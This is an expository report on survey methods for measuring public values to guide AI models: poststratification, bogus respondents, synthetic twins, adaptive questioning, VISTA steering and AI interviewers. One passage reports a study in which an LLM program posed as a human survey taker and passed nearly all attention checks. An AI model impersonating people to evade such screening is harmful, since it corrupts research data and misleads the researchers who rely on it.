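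1. *Multilevel regression.* A statistical model predicts the answer for each combination from its traits, using everyone's responses. It then adjusts the prediction towards what the people in that combination actually answered, and adjusts it further the more of them there are.
2. *Poststratification.* The researcher averages the estimates in proportion to how many people of each kind the census counted.

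Suppose the model predicts that 52 per cent of older graduates in one state will agree, and eight of the ten who answered do. If such groups typically differ from their predictions by about 10 points, the prediction counts for as much as 25 respondents. The estimate is then (8 + 25 × 0.52)/35, or 60 per cent. If 200 out of 250 had agreed, the estimate would be 77 per cent, because the answers would outweigh the prediction.

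The method prevents extreme estimates based on a handful of people, but it also makes unusual groups look more typical than they are. If nearly everyone in a small religious community puts family duty first, ten interviews there would barely move the estimate away from the views of people of the same age and education elsewhere. Adding religion to the model would help with the first step, but the second step would then need counts of each religion by age, education and state, and the American census does not collect data on religion.

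### A large American sample

Anthropic Public Record, an example of an AI company's survey of the general public, covered 51,993 people aged 16 and over. The polling company YouGov collected the answers from its own online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in June 2026.

YouGov in effect ran 52 surveys side by side, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most of them and about 500 in six, including Wyoming and Vermont. Within each state it set quotas (target numbers of respondents) by age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. The sample was then weighted on the same traits and on state. The number of respondents ranged from 232 in Alaska to 1,902 in New York.

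The national margin of error is 0.6 points. An unweighted random sample of this size would have a margin of about 0.4, so the effective sample size is only about half of the 51,993 respondents. Much of the loss probably comes from aiming for a similar number of respondents in every state. California has more than a tenth of the country's population but supplied at most 1,902 respondents, under 4 per cent of the total, so each of them needs a large weight. The similar targets do allow estimates for small states, but imprecise ones. The margin in Wyoming is 9.1 points, as wide as in a random sample of about 116 people.

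All these margins cover error from chance, but not any difference between people who chose to join YouGov's panel and people who never would. Anthropic defines the surveyed population as internet users but weights the results to all residents aged 16 and over, so the online respondents stand in for people who are offline.

The questions concern AI and do not measure moral values. Respondents chose their three greatest hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48 per cent picked curing diseases such as cancer. Sixty-four per cent were worried about job losses, 71 per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about it. Anthropic says it is treating the results as a baseline and plans to repeat the survey regularly, but this is a baseline for tracking opinion about AI, not the population's values. The same sampling design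 could be used equally well for questions about values.

### Careless, dishonest and automated answers

Everything so far assumes that respondents read the questions and answer for themselves, but many in opt-in panels do not. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) examined the responses of 11,114 Americans to an online opt-in survey in November 2024. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6 per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist. Eighteen per cent answered yes to at least one of the four.

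Respondents who answer at random distort estimates of rare opinions the most. If 18 per cent of a sample answered yes or no at random, an act that 2 per cent of honest respondents approved of would appear to have about 11 per cent approval. An approval figure of 80 per cent would fall only to about 75.

Many bogus respondents simply say yes rather than answering at random. In Mercer's survey, 7 per cent answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, some about rare experiences. In an earlier comparison with a similar set of questions, the figure was 8 per cent for opt-in samples and 1 to 2 per cent for probability panels. On a Schwartz questionnaire, someone who ticks "like me" for every portrait scores zero on every value after centring, which flattens the population's profile.

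Weighting can increase the influence of bogus respondents, who often claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, probably because some surveys look for such people. If the panel has too few young Hispanic adults, weighting will count the answers from that group more heavily, even though they are the most likely to be bogus.

Mercer compared three ways of removing bad respondents:

- *Trap questions.* Dropping everyone who failed one cut the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7 to 1 per cent, and the share of nonsensical, irrelevant or otherwise problematic written answers from 12 to 7 per cent.
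- *Automated screening.* A commercial system flagged nearly half of the respondents. Excluding them had similar effects, with 2 per cent yes-sayers and 5 per cent problematic written answers, but far fewer people remained.
- *Matching names to voter records.* This discarded 64 per cent of the sample and raised the share of yes-sayers to 12 per cent. People who declined to give their names turned out to be more honest on average than those who agreed.

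For a ten-question survey, screening beforehand may be more practical than traps, at a higher cost in recruitment.

The same screening may no longer stop a language model. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys on its own while posing as a person. It passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks. The checks it got past included logic puzzles and questions that few people can answer but a program easily can, so that a correct answer exposes the program. This result shows that such a program could get through screening, but it does not measure how many do.

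There are few estimates of how often participants use AI to answer surveys, and they measure different things. In Mercer's survey, about 1 per cent of written answers were probably the work of AI. That is a minimum, since these answers were noticed because of their style and subtler ones could have been missed, and the data date from 2024. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying a question does not prove that someone gave it to a chatbot, so the two figures leave a very wide range of possible rates.

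Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and treats separate risks as one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers another study, which concluded "not yet". Both teams include people who work for Prolific, which sells access to online respondents, though an outside researcher called the second study rigorous. Others think fraud by paid human respondents is the larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes tracing apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

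How a panel recruits and pays people affects how profitable cheating is. In an example from Pew Research Center, someone with five automated accounts on opt-in panels who completes 200 one-dollar surveys a day on each account would earn 30,000 dollars a month. A member of Pew's own panel, who has one account and receives fewer than two surveys a month, would earn about 22 dollars.

AI-written answers are also a danger to a survey meant to guide a language model because, unlike the noise from random clicking, they lean towards the moral tendencies that developers trained into the chatbot. If enough of them entered the baseline, the developer would be adjusting one model towards another and presenting the result as public opinion. The model would then seem to agree with the public, which would make the comparison look reassuring.

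### Replacing respondents with a model

Some researchers deliberately replace human respondents with synthetic ones, which are language models prompted to answer a survey as if they were particular people. If synthetic respondents gave the answers real people would give, a developer could skip the panel and update the baseline every night.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a large test of the idea by Pew Research Center. The researchers built digital twins of 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 respondents from the January, March and April 2026 waves of the American Trends Panel. Each twin's prompt included the person's age, sex, income, religious attendance, past votes and 71 answers from an earlier survey, on questions such as whether most people can be trusted and whether a person must believe in God to be moral. It also included notes on the person that GPT-5.1 had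 written in the role of a social scientist. The model answered one question at a time and could see its previous answers. The researchers then weighted the twins like real respondents.

Across nearly 300 questions, the synthetic results were off by an average of 12 percentage points, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of the questions. Estimates for Republicans and Black adults were especially inaccurate. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. A developer who relied on them could therefore find moral divisions between groups where there are almost none.

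The twins' answers also varied much less than people's. Pew Research Center found that on 47 per cent of the questions, at least one available answer attracted no twins, which never happened with the human respondents. Ninety-eight per cent of the twins said China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that when an opinion question offered "not sure", people chose it 16 per cent of the time and twins 4 per cent. A survey about chatbots giving moral advice needs that option, since many people will never have thought about the matter.

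The simulated public's answers depended on the model used. Pew Research Center ran the January wave with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the average error was 13.3 points with GPT-5.1 and 11.4 points with Opus. When asked about the way things were going in the country, GPT-5.1 answered "dissatisfied" for every twin. Opus did so for 70 per cent of its twins, close to the 69 per cent of the public who were dissatisfied. The question most like one in a moral survey was whether abortion should be legal.

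| Abortion should be | US adults | GPT-5.1 twins | Claude Opus 4.6 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 16% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 32% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 49% | 37% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 4% | 0% |

The Opus twins came close to the overall split between legal and illegal but left out the tenth of the population that wants a complete ban. The majority of GPT-5.1 twins took the opposite side from the majority of the public. Across the survey, GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus the middle, so a developer using twins would partly be measuring the model's habits.

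The twins' answers also failed to track a change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 per cent in April, while the synthetic figure was 46 per cent both times. Moral values change more slowly than approval ratings, but a method that misses changes in opinion cannot keep a baseline up to date.

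The test is limited as evidence about values because most of the questions were political and newer models may do better. Pew Research Center also acknowledges that asking a model directly for a population's average usually produces more accurate totals than simulating individuals as twins. It chose twins because they allow comparisons between groups and show where a model goes wrong.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) helps explain why detailed twins still fail. The study built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their replies to 15 attitude questions with that participant's own. It also estimated the average answers of people with the same attributes. Real participants' answers had a correlation of 0.44 with those averages, compared with 0.59 for synthetic answers generated by Gemini and 0.55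 for those generated by GPT-5-mini. The synthetic respondents were therefore more typical of people with their attributes than real people are. Their answers also varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the humans. The study supports using synthetic respondents to try out a questionnaire or compare broad groups, but not to represent individuals.

Twins based on interviews provide more favourable evidence. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an earlier project that used interview transcripts from over 1,000 people and reached 85 per cent accuracy on the General Social Survey, an American questionnaire, relative to how often people repeat their own earlier answers. However, the researchers first had to interview every person, so the method extends a human sample rather than replacing it.

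### Populations built from value profiles

Another approach gives a model people's values instead of their demographic traits. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built each persona from one World Values Survey participant's answers to ten questions. Researchers use these questions to place societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. A language model turned each answer into a sentence beginning "You", and these sentences made up the persona.

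The researchers then asked a model how likely each persona was to choose each answer to 35 other questions from the same survey, including several moral questions, such as those on divorce and bribery. They averaged the results for each country. They tested 12 models on ten countries. They chose nine of the countries because their values lie at the extremes of the world's range.

For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the country's average answers better than asking the model to answer as a typical human, a typical citizen, or a person with given demographic traits. The largest gains came in countries such as Ghana, which appear little in models' training text. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off. This is encouraging for short surveys, since answers to ten well-chosen questions evidently help predict answers to many others,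 at least for a whole country.

When a sentence's wording only pushed the model towards the right answer, the model also inferred things the person had never expressed, for example that anyone opposed to homosexuality was conservative about everything. Instructions to avoid such inferences reduced the errors.

Even so, the simulated answers varied much less than people's. One common remedy is to flatten the probabilities, but this shifts the average as well. Suppose a persona has a 4 per cent chance of answering 1 on a three-point scale, 32 per cent of answering 2 and 64 per cent of answering 3, an average of 2.60. Raising each probability to the power of one half and rescaling gives 13, 36 and 51 per cent, and the average drops to 2.38. Abels and colleagues add a correction that restores it:

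new probability of answer *r* ∝ (old probability)^(1/*T*) × e^(*βr*)

*T* sets the amount of flattening, and *β* is the number that restores the original average. In the example, setting *T* = 2 changes the chances to 6, 28 and 66 per cent, so the answers are slightly more spread out than before but still average 2.60. This correction brought the spread of simulated answers much closer to that of human answers. Choosing *T* required real people's answers to other questions.

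These results conflict less with Pew Research Center's than they seem to. Abels and colleagues score a country's average answer, and a simulation can get the average right while getting the share of people who gave each answer wrong, much as the Opus twins did on abortion. Abels and colleagues also claim accuracy only for populations, not individuals, and they tested only questions from the World Values Survey, whose subject matter models may know unusually well.

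The personas also depend on a recent human sample, because each begins with a real person's answers. A developer could use them to guess how a surveyed population would answer questions it was not asked, and then put the most uncertain or consequential questions to real people. Abels and colleagues warn against using simulated answers as a substitute for public consultation or in high-stakes decisions, and both warnings apply to setting the values of a widely used model.

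## How to choose the next question

Adaptive questioning chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. This avoids some of the waste of a printed questionnaire, which asks everyone the same questions, even when a person's earlier answers make the next one easy to guess. For example, someone who has just said that she always follows her parents' wishes will probably also say that respect for elders matters to her.

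The method is a loop, which a computer can run between one answer and the next.

1. *Start with a guess.* The program gives a probability to every value profile the person might have. Before the first answer, these probabilities describe the population as a whole.
2. *Score the questions.* For each question it has not yet asked, the program calculates how far the answer is likely to narrow down the profile.
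3. *Ask.* It puts the highest-scoring question to the person.
4. *Update.* It raises the probability of the profiles that made the answer likely and lowers the rest.
5. *Stop or repeat.* The program stops when no remaining question scores high enough, or when it has asked all ten. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

### What an answer is worth

The usual score in step 2 is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). It is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy, which has an exact definition:

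*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over all the possibilities, and the result is in bits. Two equally likely possibilities give 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 90 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of a question is then

gain = *H*(profile now) − average *H*(profile after the answer)

Suppose half of people put family duty first and the other half put personal freedom first, so the program starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which type a new respondent is. It could ask whether a daughter should give up a job abroad to look after her father. If 90 per cent of the duty type and 10 per cent of the freedom type would say yes, a respondent who says yes is 90 per cent likely to be the duty type, and one who says no is 90 per cent likely to be the freedom type. Either answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected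 gain is 0.53 bits. If 60 per cent of one type and 40 per cent of the other would say yes to a different question, the answer would leave 0.97 bits, a gain of only 0.03.

| Duty type who say yes | Freedom type who say yes | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 50% | 0.15 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The scores change with every answer. After a yes to the question about the daughter, another question with the same 90 to 10 split would add only 0.21 bits of information, because the type is already fairly certain. With more than two types, a question about a different value would often add more.

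The gain also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's profile were already known, so an unpredictable answer is not necessarily informative. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a program has to guess a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, of which only 0.17 would remain if the person's identity were known, so the question gains 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 of those would remain, so the question gains little. In a moral survey, a dilemma so contrived that people answer it almost at random would be similarly uninformative.

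### Adaptive tests in education

Examiners used adaptive questioning long before language models. In computerized adaptive testing, a candidate who answers correctly gets a harder question next, and one who answers wrongly gets an easier one. The standard version places everyone on a single scale and gives each question two numbers:

chance of a correct answer (or a yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

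Here *θ* is the person's position on the scale, *b* is the question's position, and *a* measures how sharply the answers change around *b*. The information from a question is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of a right answer given by the formula. It is greatest when *P* is one half, so the test selects questions that the person is about as likely to get right as wrong.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A common rule is to stop the test when this error falls below 0.30, on a scale where people's positions have a standard deviation of 1. That takes about 11 units of information, of which the starting guess supplies one. Each perfectly matched question with *a* = 2 adds one more, so the test would need about ten of them.

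A single scale suits values less well than it suits arithmetic, where every question has a correct answer and some people are better at the subject. Schwartz's circle of values needs at least two dimensions, and a person who cares strongly about both tradition and the welfare of strangers has no obvious place on one line.

### Language models that choose the questions

An adaptive test can only pick from questions that somebody has already written. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a language model writes the questions itself and infers the person's preferences from an open-ended exchange. These questions can be about anything, but a model that is only told to ask good questions does not calculate how useful each one would be.

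Choudhury and colleagues added that calculation. Their program prompts a language model for a varied list of hypotheses about the person, then for several multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model estimates how someone who fits each hypothesis would answer, and the program uses those estimates to calculate the question's expected information gain. After the person replies, the program discards the hypotheses that no longer fit and repeats the process.

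They tested the method mainly on Twenty Questions, a game in which the program has to identify something by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 animals when it wrote its own questions, and 93 with the calculation. When it had the same hypotheses and candidate questions but used its own judgment to pick the best question, it identified 70. When it kept track of its conclusions without the filtering step, it often proposed hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out, and it identified only 25. A capable chatbot may therefore not choose survey questions well unaided, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

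The improvement was smaller on a task closer to a values survey. The program asked five questions about a respondent's taste in films and then recommended ten films. Its recommendations received somewhat higher ratings than those based on questions chosen without the method. Language models played the respondents in both tests, so neither test shows how well the method works with people. The method also depends on a language model's estimates of how people with a given profile would answer, and language models used as synthetic respondents have been unreliable at this.

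Real answers can replace those estimates. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on past respondents' answers to predict a new person's reply to any question from their replies so far. The program treats uncertainty about a person as uncertainty about the answers that person has not yet given, and has no explicit profile. One test used 1,498 political questions from American opinion polls. In each trial, the program chose from 20 of them and tried to predict the same person's answers to five others.

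Choosing questions by expected information gain worked better than choosing them at random, and it helped most when fewer than 30 per cent of the population shared the person's answer. This is encouraging for a moral survey, because a program can predict majority views without asking anybody, but unusual convictions can be found only by asking.

The simplest version is greedy. It picks the question with the highest immediate gain, ignoring what might follow. But some questions that reveal little themselves help the program choose better ones later. Asking whether a person is religious, for example, may settle few moral issues, but it shows which questions about doctrine are worth asking. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that simulates several questions ahead, and it did better than the greedy one in every comparison. They proved that if each extra question adds less the more the program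 has already asked, the greedy version achieves at least about 63 per cent of the total gain from the best possible set of questions.

### VISTA

VISTA, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, is the program closest to the survey in this proposal. They describe it as the first to infer a person's values from a few survey answers, adjust a language model to match those values, and choose what to ask and when to stop.

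The main data came from 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, who each answered about 130 of 226 questions. Xu and colleagues rewrote nearly every question as a choice between two first-person statements, such as "religion is important in my life" and its negation. They trained the program on 3,956 respondents, tuned it on 848 and tested it on another 848.

An encoder, a small neural network, turns a person's chosen statements into a profile of 32 numbers and estimates how uncertain each number is. Training sets the numbers to whatever best predicts the person's other answers, so none of them stands for a named value such as benevolence or tradition. An encoder trained this way can end up giving everyone the same profile and predicting the average answer. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues added imaginary respondents who gave the opposite answer to every two-sided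 question, and trained the encoder to give them opposite profiles.

A second network turns the 32 numbers into an activation steering vector, which the program applies at the tenth layer of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The vectors for different people differ only in direction. When the model writes free text instead of choosing an answer, the network produces 16 artificial words, each a list of numbers, which go in front of the question.

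VISTA chooses each question using a variant of expected information gain. The program draws 64 possible profiles from its current estimate and works out each profile's answers to the unasked questions. It picks the question whose answer would most reduce its uncertainty about a set of target answers. Ordinary expected information gain would reward any reduction in uncertainty about the 32 numbers, even one that didn't affect the answers the developer cares about.

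The program stops when no remaining question scores above a set percentage of the person's first question's score. If the first question scored 0.20 and the cut-off were 10 per cent, the program would stop once no remaining question scored above 0.02. People whose answers are hard to predict therefore tend to get more questions. Xu and colleagues set the actual cut-off using a separate group of respondents.

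The next table compares VISTA with the standard adaptive test. Each share is a fraction of the improvement in accuracy that a person's complete answers would bring, except in the food row, where it is a fraction of the method's own improvement after all 20 questions.

| Survey | VISTA stops after | Share of gain kept | Standard test stops after | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 8.1 of 131 questions | 94% | 6.7 of 131 | 31% |
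| Medicine, science, risk and beliefs about the world | about 8 of 33 | 63% | nearly 10 of 33 | 58% |
| Simulated tastes in food | 14.7 of 20 | 96% | 10.0 of 20 | 93% |

On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after 6 per cent of the questionnaire. One question gave 44 per cent of the gain, and two gave 70 per cent. The standard test kept at most 42 per cent of the gain, even with the best of five stopping thresholds (an appendix gives the maximum as 35 per cent). The two methods' results were much closer on the other two surveys. On medicine, science and risk, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the standard test's own rule never stopped it before the limit of ten questions.

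The share of the accuracy gain that VISTA kept was 52 percentage points higher than the share kept by the standard test at its best threshold. That difference corresponds to 1.65 points of accuracy, so the full gain from knowing all of a person's answers was probably only about three points.

Xu and colleagues also compared steering with putting all of the person's answers into the prompt. Using the same answers, the steered model was right more often by 2.6 points on the World Values Survey, 0.4 on medicine, science and risk, and 9.6 on food tastes. Only the food difference is large, and those respondents were simulated. On the questions that divided World Values Survey respondents most, the difference was a negligible 0.3 points. Steering had a clear advantage in free text. When the prompt contained people's beliefs about the world, 78 per cent of the model's texts repeated them, often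 going off topic, compared with fewer than 1 per cent under steering.

The steered model correctly predicted 64.9 per cent of the World Values Survey answers it was tested on. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 73 per cent, and the encoder without the language model scored 78.9 per cent. The profile evidently contains useful information about a person, but most of it did not reach the language model.

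The method has several limits for a developer who wants to use it on a public. The value profiles come from two rich English-speaking countries. Splitting each scale in two treats someone who thinks divorce is barely justifiable as agreeing with someone who thinks it is never justifiable. Xu and colleagues steered only one small model and did not test whether steering weakens its safety training. They acknowledge that success at predicting survey answers may not carry over to concrete dilemmas. The short survey also depends on a long one, because the program could choose eight good questions only after training on thousands of nearly complete questionnaires. VISTA also adjusts a model to one person at a time rather than setting a baseline for a population.

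### One person or a whole population

The most informative question about one person may not be the most informative about the public. Suppose 5,000 people have said whether grown children must care for their parents, and half of them agreed. Only 50 people have said whether a chatbot should remind users of that duty, and 80 per cent of them agreed. A program designed to learn one new respondent's views would choose the question about care, because the person is equally likely to agree or disagree. But the developer's estimate of the public's answer to that question has a margin of error of only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 11 for the chatbot question. Adding one answer to each question would reduce the variance of the chatbot estimate about 6,000 times as much as that of the care estimate.

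So a developer who wants a baseline should score questions by their effect on the population estimates. The loop stays the same, except that the program starts each interview with the results from all earlier respondents and asks new respondents the questions whose results are least certain.

Choosing questions to suit each person can also bias the averages. Suppose half of a population is religious, and 80 per cent of religious people and 30 per cent of the others think children owe their parents care. The true figure is then 55 per cent. If the program calculates that this question is more useful to ask religious people, it may ask 90 of every 100 of them but only 10 of every 100 others. The plain average of the answers would then be 75 per cent.

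Weighting can correct this if the developer knows how likely each person was to get the question. The developer weights each answer by the inverse of that probability, so a religious person's answer has a weight of 1/0.9 and anyone else's a weight of 1/0.1. The estimate returns to 55 per cent, but ten people now supply half the total weight, so the 100 answers are only as precise as 36 equally weighted ones.

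The correction fails when some people had no chance of getting the question, just as weighting cannot make a survey represent offline people if none of them took part. A program that always asks the highest-scoring question routinely creates this problem. The developer therefore has to leave part of the choice to chance, for example by asking the highest-scoring question 80 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, and record the probabilities.

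### Letting respondents write the items

So far the developer has decided what the survey is about. In a crowdsourced adaptive survey, a method from political science, respondents supply questions as well as answers. Each person first answers an open question, such as which issue matters most to them. A language model shortens the reply to a single survey item and rejects gibberish and abuse. The item joins a bank, and later respondents rate it along with other people's items. Researchers have used this method to find out which political issues Americans consider important and which claims about politicians they believe. In a values survey, it could raise concerns no expert had thought of, such as whether a chatbot should take sides between an ageing parent and a child.

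The bank soon holds more items than anyone can rate, so an algorithm chooses which ones to show. It is a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") because a gambler faces the same choice between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. For each item, the algorithm draws a random number from a bell curve centred on the item's average rating. The curve's variance is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of ratings, so the curve narrows as the item gets more ratings. An item's chance of being shown is the share of draws in which its number is the highest, with a minimum of about 1 per cent.

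Suppose the bank has two items, one averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale after 99 ratings and the other averaging 3.8 after three. The newer item will have the higher number in 35 per cent of draws, so many people will still see it. If its average is still 3.8 after 99 ratings, that chance falls to 8 per cent. The algorithm therefore tries each item but rarely shows the ones that do badly.

Because the algorithm favours high ratings, it will promote statements that nearly everyone endorses. "People should be kind" would probably do very well, but it would not help a developer decide anything. The developer could instead reward items that divide people or help to predict other answers. Items that arrive late also get fewer ratings, and a concern that matters only to a small community may never rise far above the minimum. The method is also poorly suited to tracking change, because next year's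 bank will contain different items. It seems most useful before the main survey, for finding out what to ask.

### When adaptive choice does no better than chance

Adaptive questioning relies on earlier answers, so it works less well when those answers mislead. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) note that it assumes that people's preferences are stable, that the program has the right model of how people decide, and that their answers contain little noise. They argue that moral judgements may violate all three assumptions. People do change their answers when asked about the same moral dilemma again, and philosophers have questioned whether the moral weight of a case is just the sum of the weights of its features.

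Keswani and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating people who chose between pairs of cases, much like the pairs of kidney patients. Each case had 3 to 15 features, and each simulated person gave every feature a weight. Using each of three methods, two adaptive and one random, they asked up to 50 questions and then predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new pairs. One adaptive method chose the pairs closest to the boundary between the two predicted choices. The other was Bayesian and chose pairs by expected information gain.

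In the stability tests, the simulated people changed their weights partway through. Some dropped all but one feature, some went from one feature to many, and some adopted completely new weights. Before the change, both adaptive methods did better than random questions. With five features, the Bayesian method usually regained its lead within 10 to 20 questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods, which had chosen those earlier questions to fit the old weights, were often no better than random choice for the rest of the run, and sometimes worse.

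When the program's assumption about how people decide was wrong, the adaptive methods mostly lost their advantage over choosing questions at random, but they did not do worse. The program assumed that people add up weighted features, but some of the simulated people followed if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 regardless of exact age. Others let one feature change the importance of another, or used information the program did not have. The further their reasoning was from the program's assumption, the closer the adaptive methods' results were to those of random choice.

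The effect of noise depended on its source. The Bayesian method stayed ahead if people had fixed weights and only slipped occasionally on nearly equal cases, but its lead disappeared in most settings if their weights shifted a little with every answer. In a survey of values, an occasional mistaken click is the first kind of noise, while real uncertainty about how much family duty should count is closer to the second.

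These results come from simulated people with simple rules, so they show how adaptive questioning can fail but not how often it would fail with a real public. A ten-question survey would also end before most of the simulated changes took place. The danger in such a short survey would be that a hasty first answer misdirects the other nine questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less weight, which is feasible with 50 questions but would lose too much information with ten. They also propose comparing adaptive choice with a fixed set of the questions that revealed the most about earlier respondents, which is a stricter test than comparing it with random choice. If the fixed set did nearly as well, a developer would have little reason to accept the complications of adaptive choice.

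### Comparing people who answered different questions

One of those complications is that respondents are harder to compare when they answer different questions. Suppose Ana and Ben both score 0.8 for family duty, Ana after questions about her parents and Ben after questions about religion. Their scores are comparable only if the program is right about how answers on religion relate to family duty, including for people like Ben. When everyone answers the same questions, anyone can check the averages without relying on the program.

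The order of earlier questions can also affect the next answer. Wang and colleagues assumed that it does not, and trained their model on shuffled sequences. An adaptive survey cannot spread such effects evenly by shuffling. It tends to ask religious people about God and others about hospitals before a question about euthanasia, which could make the two groups look further apart than they are.

A sensible remedy is to ask everyone the same core questions and then let the program choose the rest. The core questions should come first, in random order, so that the adaptive questions cannot influence the answers to them. The developer can then compare average answers to the core questions across groups and over time, and the program has several answers to work from before it chooses its first question.

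Asking everyone the same core questions leaves fewer questions for everything else. Suppose 1,000 people each answer six core questions and four adaptive ones from a bank of 40. Each core question gets 1,000 answers, with a margin of error of up to 3.1 percentage points. Each question in the bank gets about 100 on average, with a margin of nearly 10 points even before any weighting. The loss for individual profiles may be smaller. If VISTA's results on the World Values Survey held elsewhere, four well-chosen questions would provide more than 70 per cent of the available gain, and the core answers would add to that.

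Six core questions cannot cover all ten of Schwartz's values. A developer could use one question for each of his four broader values and the other two to ask how a model should behave towards a user. If the developer wants only population averages, the remaining four questions could be picked at random, which gives every item a known chance of selection and needs no trained program. Choosing questions based on earlier answers is worth the extra effort when the developer also wants a profile of each person or wants to know why someone gave a particular answer.

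## What an AI interviewer adds, and how it can bias answers

A questionnaire can show that someone thinks a daughter should give up her job to look after her father, but not why. An AI interviewer is a language model that conducts an open-ended interview and writes its own follow-up questions, so it can ask for the person's reasons. Because people answer in their own words, they can raise considerations the developer hadn't thought of.

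### How an interview runs

Anthropic's interviewing tool, Anthropic Interviewer, works in three stages. First, researchers set the study's goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers edit it. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, the tool looks for themes and telling quotations in the transcripts, and researchers check its interpretation.

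Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, show how the middle stage works in an open-source interviewer whose instructions they published in full. Every interview starts with the same question, which the researchers set. After each reply, a program sends a language model the instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the model returns the next question. When the interview is over, the model returns a short code instead of a question, and the program closes the chat.

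The instructions tell the model to ask one question at a time, ask for concrete events and examples, and make clear that different views are welcome. It must also "never suggest possible answers to a question, not even a broad theme". The model has a lot of freedom within these rules, since it gets a topic and may ask up to about 30 questions about it.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) gave their model less freedom. They wrote all the main questions themselves, and the model only added follow-ups, reworded questions to fit earlier answers and skipped any the person had already answered. This stricter design suits a developer who wants to compare answers across groups or years, because everyone gets nearly the same main questions.

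### From an opinion to the reason behind it

Suppose the survey asks whether the daughter should come home, and Vera, a retired nurse, says she should. The interviewer asks why. Vera replies that nobody else will look after him properly. Asked what she means by "properly", she describes patients in understaffed care homes who waited hours for a drink of water. The interviewer then asks whether her answer would change if a good home had a place for him. Vera says it would, and that the daughter could then keep her job.

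Vera's opinion came from concern for the father's welfare. Another respondent might also say that the daughter should come home, but because a child belongs with her father however good the care home is. On a questionnaire, the two would have given the same answer. A model trained only on that answer would have no basis for choosing between their views when a user's father has been offered a place in an excellent care home.

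Real interviews show the same pattern. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in Germany about migration and also gave them a standard questionnaire. Supporters of the SPD and FDP parties were little more than a point apart on an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it. Yet 19 per cent of what SPD supporters said concerned social cohesion, compared with 9 per cent for FDP supporters. Wuttke and colleagues present such contrasts as illustrations, not population estimates.

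### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

Anthropic (2025) first tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals from crowdworker platforms: 1,000 from a wide range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. The interviews took 10 to 15 minutes and covered how people used AI at work and how they felt about it. Anthropic released the transcripts, so outsiders can check its interpretation.

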